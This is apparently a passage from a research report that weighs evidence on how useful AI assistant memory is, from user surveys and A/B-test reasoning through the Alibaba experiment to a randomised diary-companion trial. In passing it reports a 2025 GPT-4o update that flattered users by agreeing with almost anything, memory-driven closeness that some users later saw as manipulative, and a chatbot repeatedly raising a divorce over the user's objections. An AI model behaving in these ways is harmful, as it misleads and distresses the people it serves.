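Leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of what a user wants if they misunderstand the setting. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Several thought memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought the company trained the model on their conversations, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all. Even an AI researcher among them had never used it. Eighteen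 interviews can't establish how common these beliefs are, but they show that regular users of AI assistants can hold them.

Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat has no reason to look for a way to turn it off. The same belief can make praise for memory misleading. One participant liked not having to repeat everything while working on a large assignment, but had also told the interviewers that memory did not carry over between chats. That person may have been praising the context window, which works just as well with persistent memory off. A survey on whether people find memory useful could therefore count support for a feature that would remain even if persistent memory were banned.

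ChatGPT's own notices may not correct these beliefs. OpenAI said in September 2024 that ChatGPT would tell users when it updated a memory. When Zaman and Hoque tried the product themselves, ChatGPT sometimes saved something without showing the notice.

Awareness of related settings also seems low. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Respondents also saw six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, including that settings for deleting chats or stopping their storage vary between providers. Overall, 43% knew none of the six, as did about a third of self-described active AI users. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and offers a rival chat service, so it has an interest in these results. The survey reports nothing about memory settings, but people who don't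 know that chatbots train on their chats may well not know about memory either.

### Why people switch memory off, or keep it on

An opt-out can mean that someone finds memory useless, that it harms their work, or that they find it useful but worry about privacy. When ChatGPT began to use past conversations, VentureBeat quoted Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who expected many people to love the feature but did not plan to turn it on. He did not want an assistant he used for work to bring up personal details or subtly change its answers because of earlier chats. For someone like him, the usefulness cost of losing memory may be negative. A user who opts out only for privacy may give up some convenience. The opt-out rate counts both users the same way, so a company would have to ask for their reasons to tell them apart.

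People with privacy concerns may also keep memory on. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences, which lists of sensitive data often leave out. They note that their data can't show how common the wish to have an assistant forget something is, because they recruited only people who had felt it.

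People who opt out of memory often want an assistant to forget one subject and remember the rest. Xu and colleagues built a filter that keeps chats about chosen subjects out of memory, and 15 participants found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. If a company added such a filter, its opt-out rate might fall even though memory had become no more useful.

Some users have reason to worry about what is in their saved memories. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. Garimella found identifying details about other people, such as children's names and spouses' employers, in the memories of 205 of the 766 users. A user who has never opened the list of saved memories doesn't know what is there, so keeping memory on is weak evidence that they consent to it.

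Bundling memory with paid plans makes the rates harder to interpret. OpenAI gave chat-history reference to Plus and Pro subscribers first, and free users got a lighter version two months later. Anthropic offered memory to paying customers nearly six months before free users. If subscriptions rose after such a release, the company couldn't attribute the rise to memory alone, because a subscription buys other features as well. Opt-out rates are also hard to compare between plans, because paying users probably use the assistant more and so have more sessions in which memory could matter.

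Some features also require memory to be on, such as Claude's monthly recap, which shows users the topics they spent time on and how they work with Claude. Some people may keep memory on only because they like the recap.

A count of account settings also misses people who switch memory off occasionally. Claude users can turn it off for a single chat before sending the first message. The share of chats people start without memory for each type of task would show which tasks they expect memory to interfere with. This would be more informative than an account setting they may have last looked at a year ago.

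### Putting a price on memory

A price could show how strongly people feel about an assistant's memory, which an on-off setting can't. The two prices to measure are willingness to pay, the most that someone whose assistant lacks memory would pay to get it, and willingness to accept, the least that someone who has it would accept to give it up. Zou's survey of subscription features didn't include memory, so it provides neither price.

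To measure willingness to accept, a company could offer randomly chosen users different sums to leave memory off for a month, and pay only those who did. Suppose that 20% accept $2, 45% accept $5, 70% accept $10 and 85% accept $20. The typical user then values a month of memory at between $5 and $10. The 15% who refuse even $20 are just as important for a decision about safety, because they would bear the largest losses from a ban. (These figures are invented.)

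People commonly ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Willingness to accept therefore suits a plan to withdraw memory from existing users, while willingness to pay suits a plan to launch a new assistant without it. The amount also depends on the terms of the offer. A user may accept $5 to pause memory for a month but want much more to erase two years of stored memories.

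Any price users put on memory depends on what they believe it does. Someone who doesn't notice that memory shaped an answer will undervalue it, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources under a ChatGPT answer may not show everything that influenced the answer. Someone who credits memory with what the context window does will overvalue it. A researcher could reduce both errors by asking users for a price, switching memory off for a month and then asking again. Even the second price might understate the loss from an industry-wide ban, because participants could still turn to a rival assistant.

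## What engagement and retention figures reveal

Engagement figures measure how much people use a product, and retention is the share of users still active after a stated period. Companies record both automatically for every account. Unlike an opt-out rate, they can reflect the effects of memory on people who have never heard of the memory setting. But memory can change how much people use an assistant without making it more useful to them.

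### The usual measures and the A/B test

An active day is a day when a user sends at least one message. Weekly active users are the people who use the product at least once in a week. Session length is the time between the first and last message of a visit, so it depends on a rule for when a visit ends, such as 30 minutes without a message. Counting messages doesn't require such a rule, but it counts "thanks" the same as a page of instructions.

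Retention measures what share of a group of people who joined at about the same time still use the assistant later. If 1,000 people join in March and 400 of them use the assistant in their thirteenth week, three-month retention is 40%. A claim that retention rose by 20% could then mean that it rose from 40% to 48% or from 40% to 60%.

In an interview on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the interviewer asked Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, to divide 100 points among the measures he follows. He gave them all to long-term retention, because people who come back after three months are probably getting their problems solved.

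In a product A/B test, the company assigns users at random to a version with the feature or a version without it, then compares the averages. For retention, the estimated effect is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of the memory group who stay and p₀ is the share of the other group. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the estimate, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

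where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose that 48% of the memory group and 40% of the other group stay. With 100 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +22 percentage points, so memory might even have driven people away. With 10,000 in each, it runs from 6.6 to 9.4 points.

A company can still spoil a randomised test by averaging only over people who remain active. Suppose that, without memory, 50 of 100 users would stay and send 40 messages a week each. With memory, those 50 would do the same, but ten light users would also stay and send 10 messages each. Total weekly messages would rise from 2,000 to 2,100, but the average per active user would fall from 40 to 35. The company should instead average over everyone assigned to each group, recording zero messages for those who left.

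### What the companies have said about memory

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a figure for memory's effect on engagement or retention. Turley came closest when he told BG2Pod that search and personalisation had "materially moved the way that people come back to the product". He has access to OpenAI's experiments, so the remark is some evidence that the effect is positive. But he gave no number or method, and he was promoting his own product. Personalisation also includes custom instructions, not just memory.

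In the same interview, Turley attributed roughly a third of ChatGPT's past growth to removing obstacles such as the need to log in, a third to product features, and a third to better models. His examples of features were search and personalisation, so by his estimate memory contributed only part of one third. The estimate also concerns growth, which depends on attracting new users as well as keeping existing ones.

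Other statements offer even less measurable evidence. OpenAI called memory a "critical part of the ChatGPT experience" when it released its new system in June 2026. In an earlier announcement, it told business customers that memory saves time, without saying how much. The Decoder quotes Turley as predicting that people will look back on memory as a "foundational building block" of general-purpose intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the 2025 upgrade as "surprisingly great", according to Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*. These remarks show that OpenAI's leaders value memory, but they might value it as much for its effect on revenue as for its effect on users.

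OpenAI has had good opportunities to measure how memory affects retention. Fortune (2024) reported that the company first offered memory to hundreds of thousands of free and paid users and planned to review their feedback before a wider release. If OpenAI chose those users at random and compared them with a similarly sized group without memory, it could have detected a difference in retention of less than one percentage point.

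### The Heero report

The most specific published figures come from Heero, a language-learning app in which users practise by talking to a chatbot. *MMAG* (Zeppieri, 2025) proposes a design with five kinds of memory and describes a partial version built into the app. Heero adds stored messages to the model's context, dropping material when the total passes 90,000 tokens. It also keeps an encrypted biography of each learner, including details such as their goals, and places this at the start of the prompt. After Heero introduced "memory-based conversations", Zeppieri observed a 20% increase in retention over four weeks and a 30% increase in average conversation duration.

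Zeppieri describes the evaluation in one sentence and reports no control group, sample size, confidence interval or starting level of retention. The wording suggests a comparison of the app before and after the change, but the paper gives no dates for either period. If retention started at 40% and the increase was relative, the result would match the invented A/B test above, in which 100 users per group are too few to rule out a negative effect and 10,000 are plenty. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which sample size is closer to Heero's.

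Several other changes could have produced the increases:

- Learners may have had more time, or a stronger reason to study, in the second period. ChatGPT's own use used to fall at weekends and in summer, according to Turley.
- Heero may have changed its lessons, prices, notifications or underlying model at about the same time.
- A different advertising campaign or a mention in the press could have brought in more committed learners.
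- People may have explored the feature because it was new, an effect that could fade after four weeks.
- If unusually poor retention prompted the redesign, some recovery was likely anyway.

It is also unclear what Heero added. Zeppieri's "conversational memory" carries information between sessions, but it also lets the chatbot resolve references to earlier exercises within the same session. The paper does not describe how the app worked before. If the older version handled long conversations badly, part of the improvement came from giving the model a fuller transcript of the current chat, which does not require persistent memory.

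Longer conversations may be a good sign in a language app, since talking is how the learner practises. The same increase would be less welcome in an assistant used to fill in a tax form. Zeppieri concludes that the feature made conversations more engaging without reducing comfort, and lists helpfulness, intrusiveness and emotional impact among the things to measure, but reports no scores for any of them. The figures are consistent with a real benefit from memory, but they are too limited to estimate its size or to justify applying the 20% to ChatGPT or Claude.

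### Why users with memory may stay longer anyway

A company that hasn't run an experiment might compare users who have memory on with those who have it off. This comparison suffers from selection bias, which arises when the people who choose a feature already differ from those who don't. In the invented example below, memory has no effect on whether users stay. Regular users have an 80% chance of staying for three months, and occasional users have a 30% chance.

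| | Memory on | Still active | Memory off | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Occasional users | 150 | 45 (30%) | 450 | 135 (30%) |
| All users | 450 | 285 (63%) | 550 | 215 (39%) |

Users with memory on are 24 percentage points more likely to stay, but only because regular users are more likely to turn it on. The gap disappears when the company compares regular users with each other and occasional users with each other. To make such comparisons in practice, the company would have to know which traits matter and measure them before memory could affect them. For example, it can count last month's messages, but it may not know which users have just started a dissertation.

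Comparing people by the number of memories they have stored is even worse, because a large store is partly a result of staying. A user who leaves after two days has little time to accumulate memories. In the donated chat histories, saved memories were more common among people who had sent more messages.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Where memory is on by default, some of the people who turn it off are expert users of the product who are unlikely to leave it. Their high retention would make memory look useless or harmful.

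Netflix faces a similar problem, because a person who watches a recommended film might have found it anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of viewers' choices from ordinary viewing data, then checked its predictions against an experiment that randomly altered the recommendations. An AI company could check its own statistical model by withholding a few retrieved memories at random and testing whether the model predicts what users do next. Without that check, even a sophisticated model can reproduce the error in the table.

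### Why more use can mean less value

A better answer can shorten a conversation. With memory off, the diver in OpenAI's camera example may need a second message to name the equipment. Memory would then halve the number of messages and save the user time, but measured engagement would fall. *Exploitation and Exploration*, a study of Alibaba's Taobao marketplace, raises the same possibility for shopping, where a more precise search may reduce the time customers spend looking at other products.

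Problems with memory can raise engagement figures. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes a software engineer in Utah who told a chatbot about his divorce so it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule or complained about work, and kept doing so after he objected. Each objection would have counted as engagement because it was another message.

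Some people use an assistant more because it feels like a friend. People who had gone through delusional episodes involving ChatGPT told Futurism that it began to seem as if it knew them after the April 2025 memory upgrade. Some who recovered later saw that closeness as manipulative. These accounts are anecdotal and can't establish that memory caused the episodes, but they do show that people can later regret heavy use.

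Random assignment can show what caused a change in use, but not whether the change was good. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the updated model agreed with almost anything users said. OpenAI soon had to correct it, and said afterwards that its A/B tests had seemed to indicate that the users who tried the model liked it.

Active days are somewhat more informative than messages per session. A user who saves time on each question may bring more questions, so memory could shorten sessions and increase the number of days the user is active. Seeing both changes would be better evidence that memory was useful than seeing longer sessions alone. Evidence that users also had to repeat less information would strengthen the case.

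### When leaving is expensive

Retention is also ambiguous because people may stay with an assistant they no longer prefer. Suppose a rival would save a user one minute a week, but giving it the information the old assistant has stored would take an hour. The user would need 60 weeks to recover that time, and many would not bother to switch. Memory would then increase retention even though the rival would serve those users better.

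Grush (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that, in his experience, a new assistant usually needs a lot of input before it gives the responses he wants. That effort makes memory the "moat" that Kantrowitz described.

This lock-in matters to the argument about safety because it would make retention a poor guide to what users lose. If every firm turned memory off, users would lose the help it gives them, but also a reason to stay with an inferior product. A company's retention figure combines the two effects, and only the first is part of the usefulness cost. The figure also counts people as retained when they have moved only their memory-dependent projects to a rival.

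Import tools could help show whether a stored history keeps people mainly by making it hard to leave. If it does, more users should leave once they can move their history easily, especially those with the longest histories. A company could compare departures before and after a rival's import tool appeared, among users with large and small memory stores. Suppose that 2% of each group had been leaving every month, and that the rate then rose to 5% among users with large stores but stayed at 2% among the rest. That would suggest that the difficulty of moving had kept some users with large stores from leaving.

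People who take their memories with them when they leave an assistant evidently want to keep them, so a rise in departures would not mean that memory was useless. To measure usefulness, a rival assistant could offer its memory import tool to a random half of its new users and compare three-month retention between the two groups. If memory helps, users who start with imported memories would get better answers from the beginning. They could take those memories elsewhere just as easily, so a difference between the groups would reflect lock-in much less than ordinary retention figures do.

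The real releases of memory features are poor tests because too many other things changed at the same time. When Anthropic made memory free and introduced its import tool in March 2026, it had also recently made file creation and other paid features free, according to TechRider's *Claude oferă un upgrade gratuit tuturor utilizatorilor*. Claude had also just reached the top of the free chart in Apple's US App Store. A jump in new users that month might have come from any of these.

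Importing memories also transfers less than a user might expect. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, notes that the list of memories a user pastes into Gemini contains a system's interpretation of what the person meant, which can differ from what the person said. A user who values details missing from the list still has a reason to stay with the old assistant. If few people leave after an import tool appears, they may be satisfied with the old assistant or they may distrust the copy.

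### Delayed release as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses an event outside the researcher's control that gives a feature to some people and withholds it from similar people. OpenAI's delayed European launches make such a comparison possible. Comparing the two regions after the release would not be enough, since Americans may have used ChatGPT more all along. The difference-in-differences method compares how much each region changed:

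Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

A₀ and A₁ are average use in America before and after the release there, and E₀ and E₁ are average use in Europe over the same two periods. With invented figures for active days per week:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, memory released | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Europe, memory delayed | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Difference in changes | | | +0.2 |

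Memory added an estimated 0.2 active days a week. Subtracting one region's change from the other's removes any fixed difference between the regions and any effect common to both, such as that of the flattering version of GPT-4o if it changed use by the same amount in each.

The main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that use would have changed by the same amount in both regions if neither had received memory. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether use in the two regions moved together in earlier months. Holidays could break the assumption. OpenAI introduced chat-history reference ten days before Easter 2025, and many European countries have public holidays around Easter and in May that the United States does not. If assistant use in Europe fell because fewer people were working, memory would have looked more effective than it was.

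The method also requires that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the feature, that the mix of users in each region stays stable, and that the comparison group doesn't get the feature. A European who used a foreign account to get memory early would weaken the contrast. Differences in law can affect the data as well as users' behaviour. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that recorded page views from EU users fell by about 10% under the EU's data-protection law. Some of those users may have kept visiting websites but declined tracking, in which case their visits would not have been recorded.

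OpenAI's staggered release provides a check on the estimate for subscribers. For almost two months in 2025, American subscribers had chat-history reference but American free users did not. If American free users' activity also rose 0.1 days more than European free users' activity, something other than the feature probably caused that difference. Subtracting it would reduce the estimate for subscribers from 0.2 days to 0.1. The subtraction is valid only if the outside cause affected free and paying users equally.

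The choice of release determines what the comparison measures. ChatGPT already had saved memories in April 2025, so a comparison using that month's release measures only what chat-history reference added. The 2024 release of saved memories comes closer to comparing memory with no memory, and subscribers in both Europe and Korea had to wait for it. Korea's holidays and privacy laws differ from Europe's, so similar estimates from both regions would make a purely European explanation unlikely. The June 2026 release is less promising for measuring retention because OpenAI planned to extend it from the United States to other countries within weeks.

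Even with millions of users, these estimates would be less precise than they look. A holiday or news story affects a whole region at once, so the analysis has only a few independent comparisons. OpenAI has the daily records needed for this analysis, separated by country and plan, but does not appear to have published it.

### What happened when Alibaba removed personal data

Companies seldom remove personalisation completely, even in experiments. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews field tests of recommender systems and identifies open questions about how to estimate the systems' business effects realistically. Yuan and colleagues note that ordinary A/B tests of such systems compare slightly different algorithms and usually produce small changes. One experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, made a much larger change.

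Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, studied 555,800 customers who saw the recommendations on Alibaba's home page. Three of the five researchers worked for the company. For about half the customers, chosen at random, the algorithm could use their demographic details and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the others, it could use only information about products and sellers, so it mostly showed popular goods. The experiment ran for one day in the summer of 2019, when there was no major promotion.

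On the home page, customers without personalised recommendations viewed 33.6% fewer products, and the value of their purchases fell by 81.1%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. The share of displayed products that they clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. The page showed about 280,000 different products, down from 4 million, and 1,000 of them filled 90% of the slots.

Many customers responded by using the search box, which worked as before. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the loss these searches offset. The figures are averages per customer, and sales are in the paper's own units.

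| | Change on the home page | Change in search | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −39.03 | +8.53 | 22% |
| Clicks | −4.42 | +0.31 | 7% |
| Sales value | −1.106 | +0.584 | 53% |

The loss looks even smaller relative to total sales. Purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If that percentage refers to sales value, as the paper's terms suggest, customers with personalised home pages were spending about 9.1 units through search and 1.4 through home-page recommendations. The platform's net loss of 0.52 units that day would therefore be about 5% of the two combined, far below the 81% figure.

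Customers could use search instead, much as people using an assistant without memory can supply the context themselves. Counting only how often ChatGPT gave a personalised first answer would have the same limitation as the 81% figure, because it would miss the users who then supplied that context. Even the 5% figure measures lost sales, not what customers lost. It leaves out the time they spent searching and counts purchases they might not have missed.

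Neither percentage transfers to AI assistants. A home page has to predict what a visitor wants before they type anything, whereas a chat begins with a request. Yuan and colleagues explain that a search engine depends less on personal data because it always has the customer's query, and an ordinary chat is more like a search. Features that act without a prompt, such as the updates from ChatGPT's Pulse, are more like the home page. Turley told BG2Pod that he wants the product to do much more of this. Memory could therefore become harder to replace as assistants rely less on typed requests.

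Restating information would often work better in a chat than on Alibaba, because a diver can name a camera in one sentence but a shopper can't summarise years of clicks. In the Alibaba experiment, browsing and purchases fell most among newer customers, according to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from Sun's former university. Disabling an assistant's memory would probably affect long-standing users most instead, because it has more stored about them.

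If Alibaba stopped using personal data for everyone, sellers might change their prices or stock, and popular products might run out. *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms* (2025) warns that altering some items on such a platform can shift demand for others, so an experiment on part of the market doesn't reliably predict the effect on the whole. Assistants mostly avoid this problem because one person's ChatGPT memories rarely affect another person's answers.

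Finally, a single day is too short to measure retention. Customers had no time to learn better ways of searching or to decide they preferred another shop, so the loss could have shrunk or grown over the following months. Measuring these longer-term effects in an assistant would require keeping users in randomly assigned groups long enough for their habits to change.

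## A four-month trial that varied memory at random

Sumida and colleagues ran their experiment for four months, from November 2025 to February 2026, whereas Alibaba's lasted one day. Forty people kept a diary by chatting with an AI companion called Luke. For each session, the software randomly chose how much of the earlier conversations Luke could draw on. Over 1,872 sessions, giving Luke more memory did not make people more satisfied.

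### How the trial worked

Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. After every session, the model updated a running summary of the user's conversations, limited to 150 words, which the software added to the context window for the next session. In one of the seven conditions, this summary was the only information Luke had from earlier sessions.

The other six conditions added material to the summary. In three, Luke also received the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's earlier messages, with the replies. In the remaining three, the software searched the same 10%, 50% or 100% for the ten passages most similar to the current conversation and supplied only those. A separate model judged importance, using human ratings from an earlier experiment. *Enhancing Long-term RAG Chatbots with Psychological Models of Memory Importance and Forgetting* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2025) reports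 that experiment, in which users were more satisfied with a chatbot that kept emotionally engaging memories and forgot most of the conversation.

Users rated each session from 1 to 7. Since some people mostly give sixes and others mostly give fours, the researchers converted each rating r into a distance from that user's own average:

z = (r − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the mean of the user's ratings and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If s is one point, a z of 0.5 corresponds to a rating half a point above the user's mean.

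The formula works badly for someone who gives nearly every session the same rating, because s is then close to zero. The researchers therefore left out nine users whose s was 0.5 or less. They also removed two users who had pasted in templates or AI-written text, and sessions without a valid condition or rating. That left 1,270 sessions from 29 users. Dropping people who rate everything alike could hide real indifference to memory, but the main result was the same with all 40 users included.

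Because the condition changed from session to session, each person's ratings with more memory could be compared with their own ratings with less. This removes fixed differences between users, but it allows carry-over, the effect of one session on the next. If Luke forgets an important event on Monday, the user may not mention it on Tuesday, when Luke has the full history. Such carry-over would make the conditions look more alike than they are. The design also can't detect benefits that depend on weeks of reliable memory, since nobody had the same kind of memory for long.

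### Satisfaction stayed flat as recall rose

The researchers measured recall by asking the model direct questions about past conversations. In the table, "standard tests" are three existing sets of questions about other people's conversations, and "own chats" are 316 questions about what the participants had discussed with Luke. Input tokens are the text the model had to read.

| Luke's memory | Recall, standard tests | Recall, own chats | Mean satisfaction (z) | Input tokens per session | Mean response time |
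|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7% | 44.9% | +0.02 | 1.0× | 1.9 s |
| + top 10% of messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | +0.05 | 2.9× | 2.0 s |
| + top 50% | 65.9% | 72.4% | +0.02 | 11.9× | 2.5 s |
| + full history | 70.1% | 78.8% | −0.04 | 22.0× | 3.3 s |
| + search of top 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | +0.04 | 2.3× | 2.0 s |
| + search of top 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | −0.04 | 2.5× | 2.0 s |
| + search of full history | 63.7% | 62.2% | −0.02 | 2.1× | 2.1 s |

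Recall on the standard tests rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but mean satisfaction in every condition stayed within 0.06 standard deviations of that for the summary alone. Users gave higher scores to sessions in which Luke's replies were longer or named more specific people and places, so the ratings were not simply noise.

The trial was large enough to rule out big average effects but not small ones. An equivalence test confirmed that every condition was within 0.25 standard deviations of the summary alone. For the full history, the standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −0.25 to +0.13, so a modest gain remains possible. Sumida and colleagues calculate that they had an 84.5% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 but a 20.9% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

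The difference in memory was also smaller than the standard tests suggest. On questions about the participants' own chats, the model answered 44.9% correctly with the summary condition's context and 78.8% with the full history. A summary of about 127 words can evidently preserve much of what a diary companion needs.

Every condition included the summary, so these results show only the value of memory beyond it. An eighth condition without a summary would have tested memory as a whole. Even then, participants could have read summaries of their past conversations on the screen before each session and used them to supply the context themselves.

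*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer to making the missing comparison. Over several sessions, participants whose chatbot was personalised from memory gave it about the same ratings for competence and appropriateness of replies as a control group gave theirs. Competence ratings rose from session to session in every group, so in a study of the memory group alone, the rise could have looked like an effect of memory.

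### What the larger memories cost

With the full history, Luke read 22 times as many tokens per session as with the summary alone. As the diaries got longer, token use grew, and the average session with the full history used 5.8 times as many tokens in the fourth month as in the first. Replies with the full history took 1.3 seconds longer on average, but slower sessions did not receive noticeably lower ratings.

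Searching the history used 2.1 times as many tokens as the summary alone, about a tenth of what the full history needed, and still scored 63.7% on the standard tests. A developer who kept the summary and withheld the full history would save most of the computation with no measured loss of satisfaction. The alignment tax of withholding the full history would therefore be negative in Leike's sense, at least for this diary.

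Coding agents can waste memory in a similar way. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), which uses the name MemUse for a different method, examined 8,000 attempts at programming tasks. Most of the memory entries it assessed were irrelevant to the task, and the agents didn't use most of the relevant ones. Supplying the same entries repeatedly added substantially to the token count.

### How often memory came up

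To find memory moments, the researchers had GPT-5.4 search all the transcripts for explicit cues, and human annotators confirmed 147 of the 154 candidates:

- In 62, the user restated something from an earlier session.
- In 66, Luke brought up the past unprompted.
- In 11, the user asked whether Luke remembered something.
- In 8, the user remarked that Luke had remembered.

The 147 moments amount to one for every 73 messages users wrote. Sumida and colleagues report that such moments occurred in 3.5% of sessions, or about 66, which looks too low for all four kinds together. Among rated sessions alone, users cued memory in 48 and Luke raised the past in 63. These would fit within 66 sessions only if nearly all of the 48 were also among the 63. If each of the 147 moments occurred in a different session, the share of sessions would be 7.9%.

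In a separate analysis that did not rely on explicit cues, GPT-5.4 scored 1,251 sessions from 0 to 3 for how much they depended on earlier conversations. About 65% scored 0, 33% scored 1, and 2.4% scored 2 or 3. So p, the share of sessions in which earlier information is relevant, could be about 35% for this diary if a score of 1 counts as relevant, or about 2% if it doesn't.

The Luke diarists were paid to take part, which might have affected how often they referred to the past. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the conversations of ten people who already talked to an AI companion for their own purposes. In a random sample of these users' messages, 3.4% depended on something outside the current thread. The figure fell to 1.3% when the researchers excluded cases where the earlier material was still visible on the screen. Both are lower bounds, because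 the checking procedure could remove cases but not add them.

When a message did require memory, the furthest earlier message it needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back, so pasting in the last page of a chat would rarely have supplied it. Three of the ten users had no messages in the dataset that required memory.

Behnam and colleagues also show that an average can hide the benefit of memory when few messages need it. They compared replies written with the relevant earlier messages against replies written with only the last three messages, and scored how well each matched a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 2. Supplying the earlier material raised the score by 0.455 when the reference reply depended on it. In the random sample, the average gain was 0.108, but messages that needed memory contributed only 0.004 of that, so a company that looked only at the average would mostly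 be measuring something other than memory.

### Recalling a fact and using it in conversation

Besides rarity, another explanation for the flat ratings is that Luke seldom used what it could recall. In one session, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended the other day. The model had the full history in its context window, but its reply called this a perfect way to unwind, wished the user calm and comfort, and didn't mention any music. When asked directly which artists it had recommended, the same model, given the same context, named Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians, including Ryuichi Sakamoto.

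With the full history, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about such moments correctly, but only 7.9% of the same facts appeared in its conversational replies. This 71-point gap exaggerates the problem because Luke's instructions asked for one or two sentences and each moment had about four facts attached, so a good reply would leave most of them out. The researchers' example of an ideal reply names only Sakamoto.

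A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the subject. The model's replies did so in 22.2% of the moments with the full history and 23.6% with the summary alone. Of the full-history replies, 39% were generic, 26% recalled only the gist and 24% contained invented details.

To find where the process failed, the researchers split it into two steps. The model picked out relevant details from the past in one call and wrote the reply in another, with those details supplied as notes. The reply left out the right facts in 37 of the 48 cases where the notes contained them, so this chatbot had more trouble using the information than finding it.

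*Keep It InMind* (2026) locates the failure in retrieval instead. Its questions don't resemble the stored facts they depend on. The model answered 84.0% correctly when the fact was already in the context window, but the best of six memory systems reached 14.4% when it had to find the fact first. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a diarist who mentions "the music Luke recommended" practically supplies the search terms, while a request that only indirectly involves an old fact does not.

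### The sessions in which users brought up the past

After exclusions, 16 people had 48 rated sessions in which they restated something or asked Luke to remember it. In 11 of these, a judging model found that Luke's reply showed memory of the subject. Satisfaction in those 11 was 0.56 standard deviations higher than in the other 37 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98). The model's accuracy on direct questions about the same subjects had almost no relationship with satisfaction.

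The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Sumida and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling users, but the standard formula gives −0.07 to 1.19, which includes zero. They also shuffled the labels "used memory" and "did not use memory" within each person's sessions and got a p-value of 0.23, so chance could easily have produced a difference as large as the one they found.

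Luke's use of memory was not randomly assigned either. A user in a talkative mood may give details that make a specific reply easier, and may also enjoy the session more. When the researchers adjusted for how specific Luke's replies were and how much the session depended on earlier conversations, the difference fell to 0.43 and was not statistically significant. But this adjustment could remove part of a real benefit, because using memory is one way to make a reply specific.

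A real effect of 0.56 in 3.5% of sessions would raise average satisfaction by only 0.02, far less than the main comparison could reliably detect. The expected difference between conditions is even smaller, because changing how much Luke could recall hardly changed how often it used that information. When a user brought up the past, Luke showed memory of the subject 22% to 28% of the time, whichever condition it was in.

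Luke's unprompted references to the past were usually accurate but often irrelevant to what the user was saying. Of 70 candidate recalls, another judging model rated 46 as fully accurate and three as invented, but only 32 as clearly invited by the conversation. Nine were badly timed, including one in which Luke began talking about a user's son's illness just after she had said good night. Eight of the nine occurred in rated sessions, where satisfaction was 0.48 standard deviations below the user's norm, though eight cases are too few to rule out chance.

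The way software presents stored text may encourage such interruptions. Behnam and colleagues gave a model the same ten earlier messages under two headings. Labeling them "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns from the chat increased how often the model referred to the past by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when the user's message didn't call for such references.

### Whether a newer model would change the result

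GPT-4.1-mini was already an old, small model when the trial ended. The researchers later replayed the user-cued moments with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Use" in the table is the share of replies that showed memory of the subject.

| Model | Recall, summary only | Recall, full history | Use, summary only | Use, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.9% | 78.8% | 23.6% | 22.2% |
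| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.9% | 72.3% | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 82.9% | 53.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.5 used memory more than twice as often as Luke's model, but no more often with the full history than with the summary. For developers worried about large memory stores, this suggests that a better model with a short summary could seem more attentive than a weaker model with the full history.

Two widely used systems that organise memory better also increased use. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the replies, use rose to 58.3% with Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, and 56.9% with Letta, which lets the model search an archive. A trial that gave some users one of these systems and others only the summary might therefore find a difference in satisfaction that the original trial could not.

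Some of these gains may come from wording that suggests the model remembers the user. When the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to mention specific remembered details, its score rose by 16.4 points even when it had only the summary. The judging model seems to score answers higher for phrases such as "as you mentioned", whether or not real details follow. No participant saw the replayed answers, so their effect on satisfaction is unknown.

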